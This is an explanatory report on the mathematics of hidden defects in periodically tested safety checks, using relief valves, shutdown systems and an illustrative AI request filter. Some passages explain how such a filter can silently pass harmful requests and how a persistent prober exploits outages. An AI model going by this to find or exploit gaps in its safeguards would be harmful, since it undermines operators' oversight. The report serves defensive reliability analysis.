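# Hidden defects in periodically inspected safety checks

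## Hidden defects and the downtime they cause

Reliability engineering is the study of how often equipment fails and how long it stays out of service. Part of it deals with safety checks, which are meant to stop or flag a harmful event when one occurs. Examples include relief valves, fire detectors, hospital emergency generators and, more recently, software that screens requests to AI systems. A safety check spends nearly all its time waiting, so it can break without anyone noticing, and the fault then lasts until somebody tests the check or a real emergency arrives. The mathematics of such faults is simple enough to do on paper and is mainly used to estimate how much of the time a check is not working.

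### Faults that show and faults that don't

When a web server goes down, people notice quickly, so the outage lasts about as long as the repair. A failed relief valve can go unnoticed. This spring-loaded valve stays shut at normal pressure and opens when the pressure in a vessel climbs too high. If corrosion seizes it shut, the vessel runs as usual, and nobody can tell from the pressure gauge that the valve has failed.

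A request filter, the software that reads each request to an AI system and blocks the harmful ones, can fail in the same way. For example, a configuration change could leave the filter running but make it pass every request. Ordinary users would still get their usual answers, and the status page would still show the filter as up. Only the people who sent harmful requests could report that they went through, and they have no reason to.

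If the same change had made the filter block everything, the operator would have heard about it within minutes. So the direction of a fault matters as much as its cause. In *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, its guidance for inspectors of hazardous sites, the British safety regulator HSE separates "safe" failures, which may shut a plant down for no reason, from "dangerous" ones, which may stop the safety system from acting when it should. HSE calls a dangerous failure undetected if the system's self-diagnosis does not reveal it. This report uses the plainer term "hidden defect" for a fault that gives no sign until an inspection or a demand exposes it. A revealed failure is one that people notice as soon as it occurs. An inspection is any test meant to find hidden defects, and a demand is an occasion on which the safety check has to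 work.

In *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, teaching slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen and Rausand describe a storage tank whose ordinary control system governs the rate of filling. If that system fails, for example by opening the inlet valve when it shouldn't, the tank may overflow. A separate shutdown system, with its own level sensor and valve, is there to prevent this. A demand on the shutdown system arises only when the ordinary controls fail. If the shutdown valve is stuck for five months while the ordinary controls keep working, it causes no damage and gives no warning.

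Lundteigen and Rausand then classify the downtime between two tests by type of fault. If a fault sets off an alarm, it is detected almost immediately and the system is out for the length of the repair, perhaps a few hours when technicians have access and spare parts. If a fault sets off no alarm, the system may stay out of service for a considerable time, until the next demand or the next test. They call the downtime that the operator is aware of "known unavailability" and the rest "unknown". An operator who knows that the shutdown system is out can stop filling the tank until it works again, in which case the repair adds no risk, but one who doesn't know will keep filling it.

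### Where the models come from

By the first half of the 1960s, mathematicians were asking how often to check a unit when only a check can reveal that it has failed. To answer this, they balanced the cost of inspecting against the cost of leaving a failure undiscovered.

Nuclear power then made the question somewhat more urgent. A reactor's emergency pumps and diesel generators may sit idle for years but must start immediately when needed, and operators cannot monitor most of them in the meantime. *Application of Time Dependent Unavailability Analysis to Standby Safety Systems* (Dykes, Rasmussen and Vesely, 1982) traces the engineering literature back to two 1968 papers, by Jacobs and by Epstein and Shiff, on equipment that cannot do its job while someone is testing it. In 1975 a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers gave plant engineers formulas for calculating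 a test interval from a downtime target. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) followed with computer codes for whole systems.

The NRC had also been running a course on the subject since 1975. The course notes became the *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), which sets out the standard treatment of both monitored and periodically tested parts. (A fault tree is a diagram that shows how failures of single parts combine to make a system fail.) NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) still described the NRC handbook as the leading technical source on the method.

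Oil, gas and chemical plants apply the same arithmetic to their automatic shutdown systems. The international standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 cover these systems, and HSE treats the standards as good practice. They require the owner to show by calculation that the system will be out of action for a small enough share of the time, given how reliable its parts are and how often they are tested.

### The quantities, and a filter to try them on

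The following pages use the example of a filter that screens requests to an AI system. It develops a hidden defect once every two years of working time on average. The operator inspects it every quarter by sending it a set of harmful requests and checking whether it blocks them. A broken filter takes one day to repair. These are round figures for illustration and do not describe any real filter.

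| Quantity | Symbol | Meaning | The filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | λ | expected number of new defects per year while the check is working | 0.5 a year |
| Inspection interval | τ | time from one inspection to the next | 0.25 year |
| Repair time | r | average time from discovery of a defect to the check's return to service | 1 day |
| Mean hidden time | D | average time from the start of a defect to its discovery | unknown so far |
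| Unavailability | U | long-run share of time in which the check would not work on demand | unknown so far |

The failure rate, λ, is usually assumed to be constant. Dykes and colleagues describe this physically as random shocks striking the idle equipment, any one of which may leave it unable to respond. Because the equipment is idle, a shock has no visible effect at the time. The longer the equipment sits, the more time there has been for a shock to occur.

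With a constant rate, the time until the next defect follows what statisticians call an exponential distribution. The chance that a check which works now will have developed a defect by time t is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt),

and the average wait is 1/λ. For the filter the average wait is two years. The chance of a defect within the first year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 per cent, and within the first quarter it is 1 − e^(−0.125), or 11.8 per cent. Over short periods the curve is nearly straight and engineers replace it with λt. Vesely and colleagues put the error of this shortcut at under 5 per cent as long as the probability itself is below 0.1, and the error is always on the pessimistic side. The filter is slightly past that limit: λt for one quarter is 12.5 per cent, about 6 per cent too high in relative terms.

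That hardly matters for most purposes, since nobody knows failure rates well. Vesely and colleagues care about the order of magnitude and write that "extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)".

A bigger worry is that the exponential distribution is memoryless, meaning that a check that has worked for five years is exactly as likely to break next month as one that went into service yesterday. This is doubtful for a valve that slowly corrodes. It is also doubtful for software, which does not corrode but tends to break when somebody changes it or something it depends on. Some faults do not build up with waiting time, and for these Vesely and colleagues use a separate model in which the equipment has a fixed chance of failing each time it is called on. The constant yearly failure rate remains the standard starting point because it makes the other calculations easy.

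### The sawtooth curve

Suppose that every inspection finds any defect there is and, for the moment, that repair takes no time. Right after an inspection the operator knows that the filter works, so the chance that it is down is zero. From then on the chance climbs along the curve F(t). On the eve of the next inspection it has reached 11.8 per cent. Then the operator runs the test, repairs the filter if it has failed, and the chance drops back to zero. A plot over several years is a row of identical slanted teeth, each rising steadily for three months and falling straight down. A real repair time puts a small step at the foot of each tooth, because a filter that fails its test stays down for one more day. (Inspections that overlook defects, or cause new ones, would keep the curve from returning to zero.)

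A value of 11.8 per cent on the curve is the probability the operator should assign to a filter having failed, or the average share of failed filters among a large number of them. An individual filter works, usually for many quarters in a row, then fails and stays failed until the quarter ends. Most inspections therefore find nothing. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a component that has a failure rate of two per million hours and is tested once a year. On average, about 56 yearly tests will pass before one reveals a defect. A site with 25 such components can expect to find a defect roughly every second year.

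Engineers usually want a single figure instead of the curve, so they assume a steady state. For equipment whose failures show at once, "steady state" has its everyday meaning. The chance of being down starts at zero, rises, and soon levels off at a constant value. Tang (2024), in *Availability Analysis of Standby Safety Installations in Nuclear Facilities via Renewal Theory*, derives that constant from renewal theory, the mathematics of processes that start afresh after each repair. The constant does not depend on the equipment's initial condition.

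For a check that relies on inspections at fixed dates, the curve never levels off but repeats the same tooth in every interval. Its average height over one interval is therefore also its long-run average, which is the unavailability U. Lundteigen and Rausand name two conditions for this: the interval stays the same, and each test leaves the system as good as new. If the operator starts skipping inspections, or if each repair leaves the filter a little more fragile, the teeth grow and a single value of U no longer describes the filter.

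### From a share of time to a probability

Process engineers call the average height of the curve the average probability of failure on demand, or PFDavg. Brissaud, Barros and Bérenguer (2010), in *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests*, equate it with the mean unavailability over the interval between full tests. Lundteigen and Rausand likewise interpret it as either the average chance that the system fails to respond to a demand or the average fraction of a test interval that the system is down. In one of their examples PFDavg is 0.0027, which corresponds to about 118 hours of downtime in five years, or one failed demand in about 370.

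The expected fraction of the quarter that the filter spends down is also the chance that a demand finds it down, under an assumption Vesely and colleagues state in passing, that the demand may occur uniformly at any time in the interval. The timing matters because the chance of finding the filter down is close to zero in the first week of the quarter and close to 12 per cent in the last. If a harmful request is equally likely to arrive on any day, its chance of finding the filter down is the average of the daily chances. That is the average height of the tooth, which equals the expected fraction of the quarter spent down.

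The argument fails when the timing of demands is correlated with the state of the check. If demands cluster just before inspections, they come when the chance that the check has failed is about twice the average. The problem is worse with a burglar who tries the alarm every night and breaks in on the first night it stays silent. The alarm may be dead for only 1 per cent of the year, yet it will always be dead when he breaks in. The 1 per cent is still correct as a share of time, but it is no longer the probability that the alarm fails during a break-in. An attacker who keeps probing a request filter is in the same position as the burglar.

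The standards also limit how often demands may occur. HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* restricts the simple formula to systems that face at most one demand a year and at most two demands per test. A relief valve usually meets these limits, but the filter on a public AI system appears not to, because the system may receive harmful requests every day.

The model works less well when demands are frequent, partly because a demand can reveal a defect before any inspection does. When a tank overflows, for example, everyone learns that the shutdown valve was stuck. But a harmful request may get through a filter without the operator noticing. The running example assumes that this is the case, so only the quarterly inspection reveals a defect. If harmful requests also arrive independently of the filter's condition, U is the long-run share of them that get through. They will get through in clusters,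 because the filter will stop all of them for a year or two and then stop none for some weeks.

That share depends on how long the defect stays hidden. The repair takes one day with or without an alarm, but an alarm signals the defect at once, whereas a defect found at a quarterly inspection may have been there for up to three months. The question is how large U is for the inspected filter, and how many times larger than for the same filter with an alarm.

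## Repair on failure compared with repair at inspection

With quarterly inspections, the filter is down for about 6 per cent of the time. With an alarm that reports every defect immediately, it would be down for about 0.14 per cent. Nearly all of the difference comes from the weeks in which a defect goes undetected. *Availability of Systems with or Without Inspections* (Huang and Mi, 2016) reviews the mathematics of both cases.

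### One cycle behind both formulas

A filter works for a while, fails, stays down for a while and then works again. Call one working period and the failed period after it a cycle. Over a large number of cycles, the total downtime is close to the number of cycles times the average failed period, and the total time elapsed is close to the number of cycles times the average cycle. In the ratio of the two, the number of cycles cancels:

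U = mean failed time / (mean working time + mean failed time).

The mean working time is 1/λ, which is two years for the filter. Only the failed time depends on whether there is an alarm.

If there is one, the failed period is simply the repair, which takes r on average. The ratio is r/(1/λ + r), and multiplying top and bottom by λ gives

U = λr/(1 + λr).

*Formal Availability Analysis using Theorem Proving* (2016) builds the same cycle from a working time and a repair time, but uses a repair rate μ = 1/r. In the long run, the equipment works for a fraction μ/(μ + λ) of the time, and subtracting that from 1 gives the formula above. For the filter, λr is 0.5/365, or 0.00137, so U is 0.14 per cent, or 12 hours a year.

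Now take the alarm away, and suppose for the moment that repairs are instant. The failed period starts with the defect and ends at the next inspection. If the defect begins at time t and the next inspection falls at time kτ, the defect stays hidden for kτ − t, as *Optimization of On-condition Thresholds for a System of Degrading Components* (2019) puts it. (The sum which that paper then prints for the average counts the chance of a failure in each interval twice. For the filter it would give about three days, which is far too short.)

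An easier way to the average is to count inspections. Every quarter begins with a working filter, and the chance that it fails before the quarter ends is 1 − e^(−λτ), or 11.75 per cent. Because the failure rate is constant, this chance is the same in every quarter. On average it therefore takes 1/0.1175, or 8.5, quarters until an inspection finds a defect, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. So the average cycle lasts τ/(1 − e^(−λτ)), which is 2.13 years. The filter works for two of those years. What remains is the mean hidden time:

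D = τ/(1 − e^(−λτ)) − 1/λ.

For the filter this is 0.128 years, or 47 days.

The hidden time now plays the part that the repair played before, so U = λD/(1 + λD). To get a formula without D, divide the mean working time, 1/λ, by the mean cycle, τ/(1 − e^(−λτ)), which gives the share of time in which the filter works. The unavailability is the rest:

U = 1 − (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ).

With λτ = 0.125 it comes to 6.0 per cent.

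Lundteigen and Rausand get the same results from the sawtooth curve. For the filter, the curve's average height is 6.0 per cent, which means an average of 5.5 days of downtime per quarter. All of that downtime falls in the 11.75 per cent of quarters that contain a defect, so the average downtime before a failed test is 5.5 days divided by 0.1175, which is again 47 days.

D is 46.6 days, slightly longer than half a quarter (45.6 days), because a broken filter cannot break again. In a large group of filters, more are still working in the first week of the quarter than in the last, so more fail early and then wait longer for the inspection. For short intervals D is close to τ/2 + λτ²/12, and the second term soon becomes negligible as the interval shrinks, so engineers usually write U ≈ λτ/2. This approximation gives 6.25 per cent instead of 6.0 for quarterly inspection, and 25 per cent instead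 of 21 for yearly inspection.

| Arrangement | Mean failed time | U | Downtime in an average year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm, one-day repair | 1 day | 0.14% | 12 hours |
| Quarterly inspection, instant repair | 47 days | 6.0% | 22 days |
| Yearly inspection, instant repair | 198 days | 21% | 78 days |

The last column can mislead because hardly any year is close to the average. A filter that dropped out for 86 minutes every day would also be down 6 per cent of the time, but its operator would probably notice within a week. The inspected filter instead has one outage of about 47 days every 2.1 years. An operator with 18 months of clean inspections may well have had no downtime, and may conclude that U is close to zero when it is 6 per cent.

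The argument so far assumes that each cycle is independent of the last. *Availability of Periodically Inspected Systems with Markovian Wear and Shocks* (Kharoufeh, Finkelstein and Mixon, 2006) drops this assumption. Its units wear faster in some environments than in others, and a new unit starts in whatever environment is present when the old one is replaced, so a short life makes another short life more likely. Its examples of hidden failures include the antennae of satellite tracking stations, which are remote and hard to inspect. Using a theorem by Kiessler and colleagues, the paper shows that the long-run share of working time is still the mean life divided by the mean time to replacement, provided both means weight each environment by how often replacements happen in it.

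### Adding the time for repairs and tests

A real repair takes time even after an inspection. The failed period is then D + r, and the same ratio gives

U = λ(D + r)/(1 + λ(D + r)).

A one-day repair lengthens the inspected filter's failed period from 46.6 to 47.6 days and raises its unavailability, U, from 6.00 to 6.12 per cent. Lundteigen and Rausand approximate the unavailability added by repair as λr. This term is about a fiftieth of the inspected filter's total, but nearly all of the total for the filter with the alarm. Cutting the repair from a day to an hour would therefore reduce the downtime of the filter with the alarm to a twenty-fourth of its previous value, but would hardly change that of the inspected filter.

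Repair time matters more when repairs are slow. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a safety valve deep in a subsea well, with a failure rate of eight per million hours and a test every six months. Repairing it requires hiring a rig and takes a month. The repair contributes 0.58 per cent to the unavailability and the time a failure stays hidden contributes about 1.75 per cent by the λτ/2 rule, so a quarter of the downtime comes from the repair. The repair time counts as unavailability only if the well keeps producing in the meantime.

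When a repaired unit returns to service can matter more than how long the repair takes. Sarkar and Sarkar (2000), in *Availability of a periodically inspected system under perfect repair*, assume repairs of constant length. In one of their two policies, the repair time is a whole number of inspection intervals, so a repaired unit returns to service only on an inspection date. If the filter's operator followed that policy, each one-day repair would keep the filter out of service for a full quarter, and U would be 16 per cent. Requiring a repaired filter to wait for the next scheduled review would therefore more than double the downtime, unless the system takes no requests while the filter is out of service.

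Cui and Xie (2005), in *Availability of a periodically inspected system with random repair or replacement times*, let the repair time vary and schedule the next inspection from the end of each repair, whereas Sarkar and Sarkar keep inspections on fixed dates. This choice barely changes U for the filter, which is 6.12 per cent when the interval restarts after a repair and 6.11 per cent when it does not. The variation in repair times does not affect the long-run share, because only the mean repair time enters it, but it does affect the sawtooth. Each repair of random length shifts all the later inspections of that filter, so the inspection dates in a large group of filters gradually drift apart. The chance that any one of them is down then settles at a constant value, which Cui and Xie calculate.

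Tests can also take a check out of service. A technician may have to isolate a relief valve to test it, although an operator can usually test a copy of a request filter while the original keeps running. *Availability of a system subject to hidden failure inspected at constant intervals* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2012) includes downtime from inspections as well as from repairs. If each quarterly test took the filter offline for a day, U would rise from 6.1 to about 7.1 per cent. A day offline for each test adds far more to U than a day offline for each repair, because the filter is tested every quarter but repaired only once in eight or nine quarters.

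### The constant-rate shortcut

Analysts often describe a larger system as a set of states with constant rates of moving between them, which is called a Markov model. Repair on failure fits easily, with a rate λ from "working" to "failed" and a rate μ back. Repair at inspection does not, because a hidden defect stays in place until the inspection date, when it is found and repaired, rather than being repaired at a constant rate.

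A common way round this is to replace the inspections with a constant repair rate that gives the same average delay. MathPages' *Reliability With Mixed Periodic Repairs*, a note on a mathematics website, uses the reciprocal of the mean time to repair. If defects are rare compared with inspections, they start at almost uniformly distributed times within the interval, so the mean delay is about τ/2 and the rate is 2/τ. Putting μ = 2/τ into the formula for repair on failure gives

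U ≈ λτ/(2 + λτ).

The shortcut gives 5.9 per cent for the quarterly filter, against an exact 6.0, and 20 per cent for yearly inspection, against 21.3. It is always optimistic, because the true mean hidden time is a little more than half the interval. The relative error is about λτ/6 when λτ is small. It peaks at about 12 per cent, when the inspection interval is between two and three times the check's average life, and shrinks at longer intervals.

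For a single check, the error comes entirely from approximating D as τ/2. A repair rate of 1/D gives the exact long-run result, because the ratio depends on the failed time only through its mean. MathPages notes that the mean delay approaches the whole interval when defects are frequent. Some analysts use 1/τ throughout to be safe, which for the filter would give 11 per cent, nearly twice the true figure.

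The fit is less certain with several checks. MathPages compares the shortcut with the exact solution for a pair of components that fails only when both are down. The results agree closely if one component's inspection interval is ten times as long as the other's. They agree less well if both components are inspected at the same interval and on the same dates; the pair then fails appreciably more often than the constant-rate model predicts. Its companion note, *Periodic and Continuous Repair Models*, uses a separate rate for each number of failed components. The largest gap is then about 7 per cent with four components and 18 per cent with six, and it becomes appreciable only when λτ is near 1. For the filter, λτ is 0.125, so an error in the failure rate would usually matter more.

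The shortcut also replaces the sawtooth with a constant. It sets the chance that the filter is down at 5.9 per cent on every day of the quarter, but that chance climbs from zero to 11.8 per cent over the quarter. An analyst who cares about the timing of demands should keep the inspection dates in the model.

### When the shape of the lifetime matters

Under repair on failure, the lifetime of the check affects U only through its mean. Filters that fail at random times give the same U as filters that all fail at the same age, provided their mean lifetime is the same. Under inspection, the spread of lifetimes can make a large difference, because a filter that breaks just after a test stays broken much longer than one that breaks just before a test.

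If a filter always lasts exactly two years and breaks on the morning of the eighth quarterly inspection, the operator finds and repairs the defect the same day, so U is practically zero. If the filter lasts one day longer, it passes the eighth inspection, breaks the next day and stays broken for 90 days until the ninth. The cycle is then 821 days long and U is 11 per cent, nearly twice the 6 per cent of the constant-rate model. With an alarm, the extra day would have lowered U very slightly.

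This is close to the worst case. A defect can stay hidden for at most one full interval, so U cannot exceed τ/(mean life + τ), which is 11.1 per cent for the quarterly filter whatever the distribution of lifetimes. The 6 per cent figure lies near the middle of the possible range. A lifetime that spreads smoothly over many quarters will usually give a value close to 6 per cent, because the defect is then about equally likely to start in any week of the quarter.

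When defects arrive on a schedule, as software defects may well do, how long they stay hidden depends on when the tests are done. If the operator tests the filter every quarter and installs updates the day after the test, a defect that comes with an update stays hidden for about 90 days. If the operator installs updates the day before the test, the defect stays hidden for one day. The number of tests and defects is the same in both cases.

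The lifetime distribution also determines whether it matters if a check that passes inspection is renewed. It doesn't matter with the exponential distribution, which is memoryless. It does matter for equipment that wears out. Sarkar and Sarkar consider one policy in which the operator renews the unit at every inspection and another in which the operator leaves a working unit as it is. They illustrate both with constant failure rates and with gamma-distributed lifetimes, which can describe a unit that fails only after several shocks.

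Suppose that a filter can survive one fault but not two, and that the average wait for each fault is a year. Its mean life is then two years, as before. If the operator examines the filter's condition each quarter and clears the first fault, the filter breaks only when both faults arrive within one quarter, and U is 0.9 per cent. If the operator checks only the filter's output each quarter, to confirm that harmful requests still get blocked, the first fault stays in place and U is 5.9 per cent. Most of the time, both operators would have the same record of passed tests.

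*Risk and Economic Estimation of Inspection Policy of Periodically Tested Repairable Components* assumes that tests and repairs leave a component's age unchanged and that only an overhaul makes it as good as new. If the component wears out, the teeth of the sawtooth therefore grow between overhauls. *Availability and cost assessment of systems with dormant failure undergoing sequential inspections* allows the inspection intervals to shorten as the equipment ages, with each a fixed fraction of the one before. All the figures here are also based on the assumption that inspections never miss or cause a defect.

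### From downtime to missed demands

Write δ for the number of demands a year. If misses go unnoticed and demands arrive independently of the filter's condition, the expected number of missed demands a year is simply

δ × U.

With 1,000 harmful requests a year, about 60 get through the inspected filter, compared with 1.4 for the filter with an alarm. The inspected filter lets them through in clusters of about 128, one per outage.

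Lundteigen and Rausand remark that the probability of failure on demand does not depend on the demand rate as such. This holds as long as demands leave the defect hidden. If the first missed demand reveals the defect, as with the overflowing tank, and the operator stops the process until the repair is finished, each defect can cause only one harmful event. Since the check develops at most λ defects a year, there can be no more than about λ harmful events a year, however many demands there are. For the filter, the limit is one event every two years.

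The cases in between follow from a small change to the sawtooth. Let P be the chance that the filter is down at time t after an inspection. New defects raise it at the rate λ(1 − P), and demands that reveal a defect lower it at the rate δP. If demands arrive at random and repairs are instant, the solution is

P(t) = λ/(λ + δ) × (1 − e^(−(λ + δ)t)).

Averaging this over the interval and multiplying by δ gives the number of missed demands a year. With s short for λ + δ, it is

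(λδ/s) × [1 − (1 − e^(−sτ))/(sτ)].

The bracket is the earlier formula for U with s in place of λ. For the quarterly filter the results are:

| Demands a year | Missed demands a year if nobody notices a miss | Missed demands a year if the first miss reveals the defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0060 | 0.0059 |
| 1 | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.50 |

The two columns nearly agree up to about one demand a year, because an inspection will usually come before the next demand. HSE uses the same limit for its simple formula. Below it, an operator can multiply the demand rate by U without considering whether anyone would notice a miss.

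In the bottom row, a busy filter inspected quarterly misses 120 times as many harmful requests a year if the operator learns of none of them as it does if the operator learns of every one. The first harmful request gets through, on average, within nine hours of the defect. If the operator learns of every miss, inspecting monthly instead of quarterly would therefore lower the number only from 0.50 to 0.49 a year. If the operator learns of none, the same change would lower it from 60 to about 20.

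## Inspections that miss defects or cause them

The calculations so far assume that each inspection finds any defect and leaves the filter working. But if a routing change sends all public requests around the filter while the operator's test requests still go through it, the filter will pass its quarterly test however many times the operator repeats it. If instead the filter is broken and the test shows it, but the engineer opens last quarter's results by mistake, the next inspection will probably find the defect.

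The routing change is a problem of coverage, C, the share of defects that a test can find. The misread file is a problem of detection probability, p, the chance that one inspection finds a defect that the test can detect. Both problems lengthen the time a defect stays hidden, but more frequent testing helps much more with low detection probability than with low coverage.

### Defects outside the reach of the test

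HSE gives several reasons why tests at chemical plants are incomplete. A technician cannot test an explosion-suppression canister without destroying it. Some parts cannot be reached while the plant is running, and testing others would expose workers to high pressure or toxic material. Some kinds of failure cannot be tested for directly, and sometimes the test method is inadequate.

A defect that the routine test cannot find has to wait for something more thorough, such as an overhaul or a replacement. Write T for the time between these fuller tests. Defects within reach of the routine test arise at the rate Cλ and wait half of τ on average. The others arise at the rate (1 − C)λ and wait half of T. Together they give

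U ≈ Cλτ/2 + (1 − C)λT/2.

Control Global's *SIS*, a trade-press article on automatic shutdown systems, uses the same formula. Its T is the "mission time", after which the owner replaces or rebuilds the device.

Suppose the filter's quarterly test covers 90 per cent of defects, weighted by how often they occur, and the operator rebuilds and fully checks the filter every four years. The first term is 5.6 per cent and the second is 10 per cent, so U is about 15.6 per cent. With full coverage, the same approximation gives 6.25 per cent. The defects that the quarterly test misses cause almost two-thirds of the downtime because they stay hidden for about two years on average, compared with about six weeks for the others.

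Because the second term does not contain τ, no amount of routine testing could bring the total below 10 per cent. Testing monthly instead of quarterly would lower it to 11.9 per cent. Raising coverage to 95 per cent would do more (10.9 per cent), as would a full check every two years (10.6 per cent). Control Global calls it bad practice for engineers to respond to poor coverage by repeating a partial test more often. That seems slightly harsh, since the extra tests do reduce downtime, although they don't reduce the larger term.

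Coverage is also hard to measure. Control Global says the percentage is commonly "simply an educated guess by the analyst". A wrong guess can cause a large error in U. If the filter's test covers 80 per cent of defects instead of 90, U is 25 per cent.

### Defects that a test finds only some of the time

Now suppose that the test can find every defect, but finds a given one with probability p each time. If the misses are independent, it takes 1/p inspections on average to find a defect. The first inspection comes after the usual hidden time, D, and each further one adds an interval, so the mean hidden time becomes

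D + (1/p − 1)τ.

With p = 0.5, the filter's defects stay hidden for one more quarter on average. This raises the mean hidden time from 47 days to 138, and U from 6.0 to 15.9 per cent.

That is close to the result for 90 per cent coverage, but more testing affects the two faults very differently. The following table gives U with instant repairs, calculated without the half-interval approximation, so the coverage figure for quarterly tests is 14.3 per cent instead of 15.6.

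| Inspections | Test finds every defect | C = 0.9, full test every 4 years | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 6.0% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Monthly | 2.1% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| Daily | 0.07% | 9.4% | 0.2% |

A monthly test that misses half of all defects at random is about as good as a perfect quarterly test. Running the imperfect test twice on the same day each quarter would also help, because p for the pair would be 0.75 and U would fall to 9.5 per cent. Repetition works here because each test is a new chance to find the same defect, but it does not work on the routing change because the second test takes the same route as the first.

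The reason for a miss matters more than how often misses happen. A miss belongs under p if an engineer opens the wrong file once, but under C if a script opens the wrong file every quarter. An analyst who treats the script's error as bad luck will wrongly expect repeated inspections to fix it.

This distinction is easy to miss in the mathematical literature. In *Imperfect Inspection of a System With Unrevealed Failure and an Unrevealed Defective State*, Cavalcante, Scarf and Berrade (2019) give each inspection a fixed chance of missing a failure, independent of earlier results. Their example is the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding. The barrier might rise in a test but fail in a flood because the conditions are different. But the monthly tests presumably all take place in calm conditions, so every test would miss a defect that shows only in a flood. Their formula does not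 describe this coverage problem.

Their model does describe a check that degrades before it fails. The example is an isolation valve in a pipeline, which should stop the flow when it closes. A good valve leaks less than 0.1 per cent of the normal flow, a failed one more than 2 per cent, and a defective one something in between. The inspector closes the valve and measures the flow, with some error. A failed valve is then easier to recognise than a defective one, so the model gives the two states different chances of being missed. In the paper's analysis, replacing the valve at a fixed age, whatever the inspections show, partly makes up for poor inspection because it also removes the defects that inspections have missed.

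### Partial tests on a group of sensors

Brissaud and colleagues extend the coverage model to M-out-of-N systems, which have N identical components and work as long as at least M of them do. A partial test finds a share E of each component's defects (E plays the part of C above), and a full test finds them all. Take a moment t after the last full test, and let s be the time of the latest partial test. A component works at t if no findable defect has arisen since s and no other defect has arisen since the full test. The chance of that is

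A(t) = e^(−Eλ(t − s)) × e^(−(1 − E)λt).

If the components fail independently, the chance that exactly k of them work is (N choose k) × A^k × (1 − A)^(N − k). Adding this up for every k from M to N gives the chance that the system works. The unavailability is one minus that chance, averaged over the time between full tests.

Their example is a room in which nitrogen keeps the oxygen level too low for fire but high enough for people. Six transmitters measure the oxygen, and any two are enough. Technicians test all six fully once a year and do three partial tests in between, which consist of visual inspections and electronic checks.

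Over 96 transmitter-years, the partial tests found 16 failures and the full tests found 35. If partial tests could detect every failure, each of the four test dates in the year would account for about 13 of the 51 failures. The three partial test dates instead account for about five each. The paper therefore estimates that partial tests can detect 42 per cent of failures (E), and that each transmitter fails about 0.53 times a year, close to the rate assumed for the filter.

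A low detection probability could produce the same totals. With p of about 0.25 and full coverage, the three partial tests would also find about 16 failures. But they would find roughly three, then six, then seven, because missed failures accumulate from one test to the next, whereas the numbers stay level under incomplete coverage. Given enough failures, an operator who records the result of each test separately can therefore distinguish low detection probability from incomplete coverage, but the paper gives only the total.

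Partial tests reduce the system's unavailability fivefold, from 1.03 to 0.206 per cent, even though they miss more than half of all failures. For a single transmitter, the same tests would lower U only from 22 to 16 per cent. But the system fails only when at least five transmitters are down together, so its unavailability falls by a factor of roughly 22/16 to the fifth power, which is about five. This gain depends on the transmitters failing independently, and the paper leaves out faults that they share.

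Moving the partial tests from months 3, 6 and 9 to about months 4.8, 7.8 and 10.1 lowers the average to 0.187 per cent and cuts the peak by more than a quarter. The later schedule helps because failures that the partial tests cannot detect accumulate until the full test, leaving fewer spare working transmitters late in the year, when a further failure does more harm.

### Downtime and defects that testing causes

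More testing is not always better, because tests have drawbacks. Golay (2005), in *Risk-Informed Operational Decision Management (RIODM)*, lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists several. Testing takes the equipment out of service for a while and wears it out, and the staff may damage it, return it to service incorrectly or take the wrong component out of service. But a test also exercises the equipment and keeps the testing team in practice.

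Golay adds these effects to the sawtooth. Let Q₀ be the chance that the equipment is already down when a new interval begins, either because the last test did not look for the defect or because someone caused it during a test or repair. With a standby period s, a test of length t and a repair of length r after a fraction f of tests,

U = [Q₀s + (1 − Q₀)λs²/2 + t + fr] / (s + t + r).

In Golay's example, the equipment fails once per 10,000 hours and stands by for 1,000 hours between tests. Random defects alone make it unavailable 5 per cent of the time. Adding a 25-hour test, with a 60-hour repair after one test in a hundred, raises this to 7 per cent. A Q₀ of 2 per cent raises it further, to 8.7 per cent. Golay says human errors are typically the most important contribution, although he gives no data for this in the slides.

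Errors made during tests limit what frequent testing can achieve. Suppose one inspection in fifty leaves the filter switched off, and the next inspection always finds this. The filter's unavailability then rises from 6.0 to 7.9 per cent. Daily testing would nearly eliminate the original 6 per cent but leave the extra 2 percentage points, because every test brings a new chance of the same slip. If the quarterly inspections neither find nor correct the slip, the filter stays off until the four-yearly check. The slip alone would then keep the filter off about 14 per cent of the time.

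False alarms, in which a working check fails its test, reduce availability less. If one in ten tests of a working filter gave a false alarm, and each led to a one-day repair, the added downtime would be about 0.1 per cent. False alarms could do more harm by leading engineers to ignore alarms. About 12 per cent of quarterly inspections find a broken filter, so more than two in five alarms would be false.

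The same setting often affects both errors. An inspector who allows a higher measured flow through the isolation valve before rejecting it will reject fewer good valves but pass more failed ones. Cavalcante and colleagues also consider policies of replacing a valve only after it fails several inspections in a row. This screens out some false alarms, but a failed valve stays in service while the inspector waits.

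### Relief valves at Savannah River

The Savannah River Site, a US Department of Energy nuclear complex in South Carolina, tests all its relief valves in one workshop. Technicians raise the pressure until the valve opens, and count it as stuck shut if that takes at least 1.5 times its set pressure. *Statistical Performance Evaluation of Spring Operated Pressure Relief Valve Reliability Improvements 2004 to 2014* (Watson, Gross and Harris, 2015) covers 1,447 used valves, tested an average of 3.9 years after installation. Fifteen, or about 1 per cent, were stuck shut. If they stuck at random times during those years, the average unavailability was about 0.5 per cent.

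Whether they did is uncertain, because a test can reveal a failure without showing when it happened. Watson and colleagues estimated when the valves had failed by taking them apart and judging how long the damage had taken to develop.

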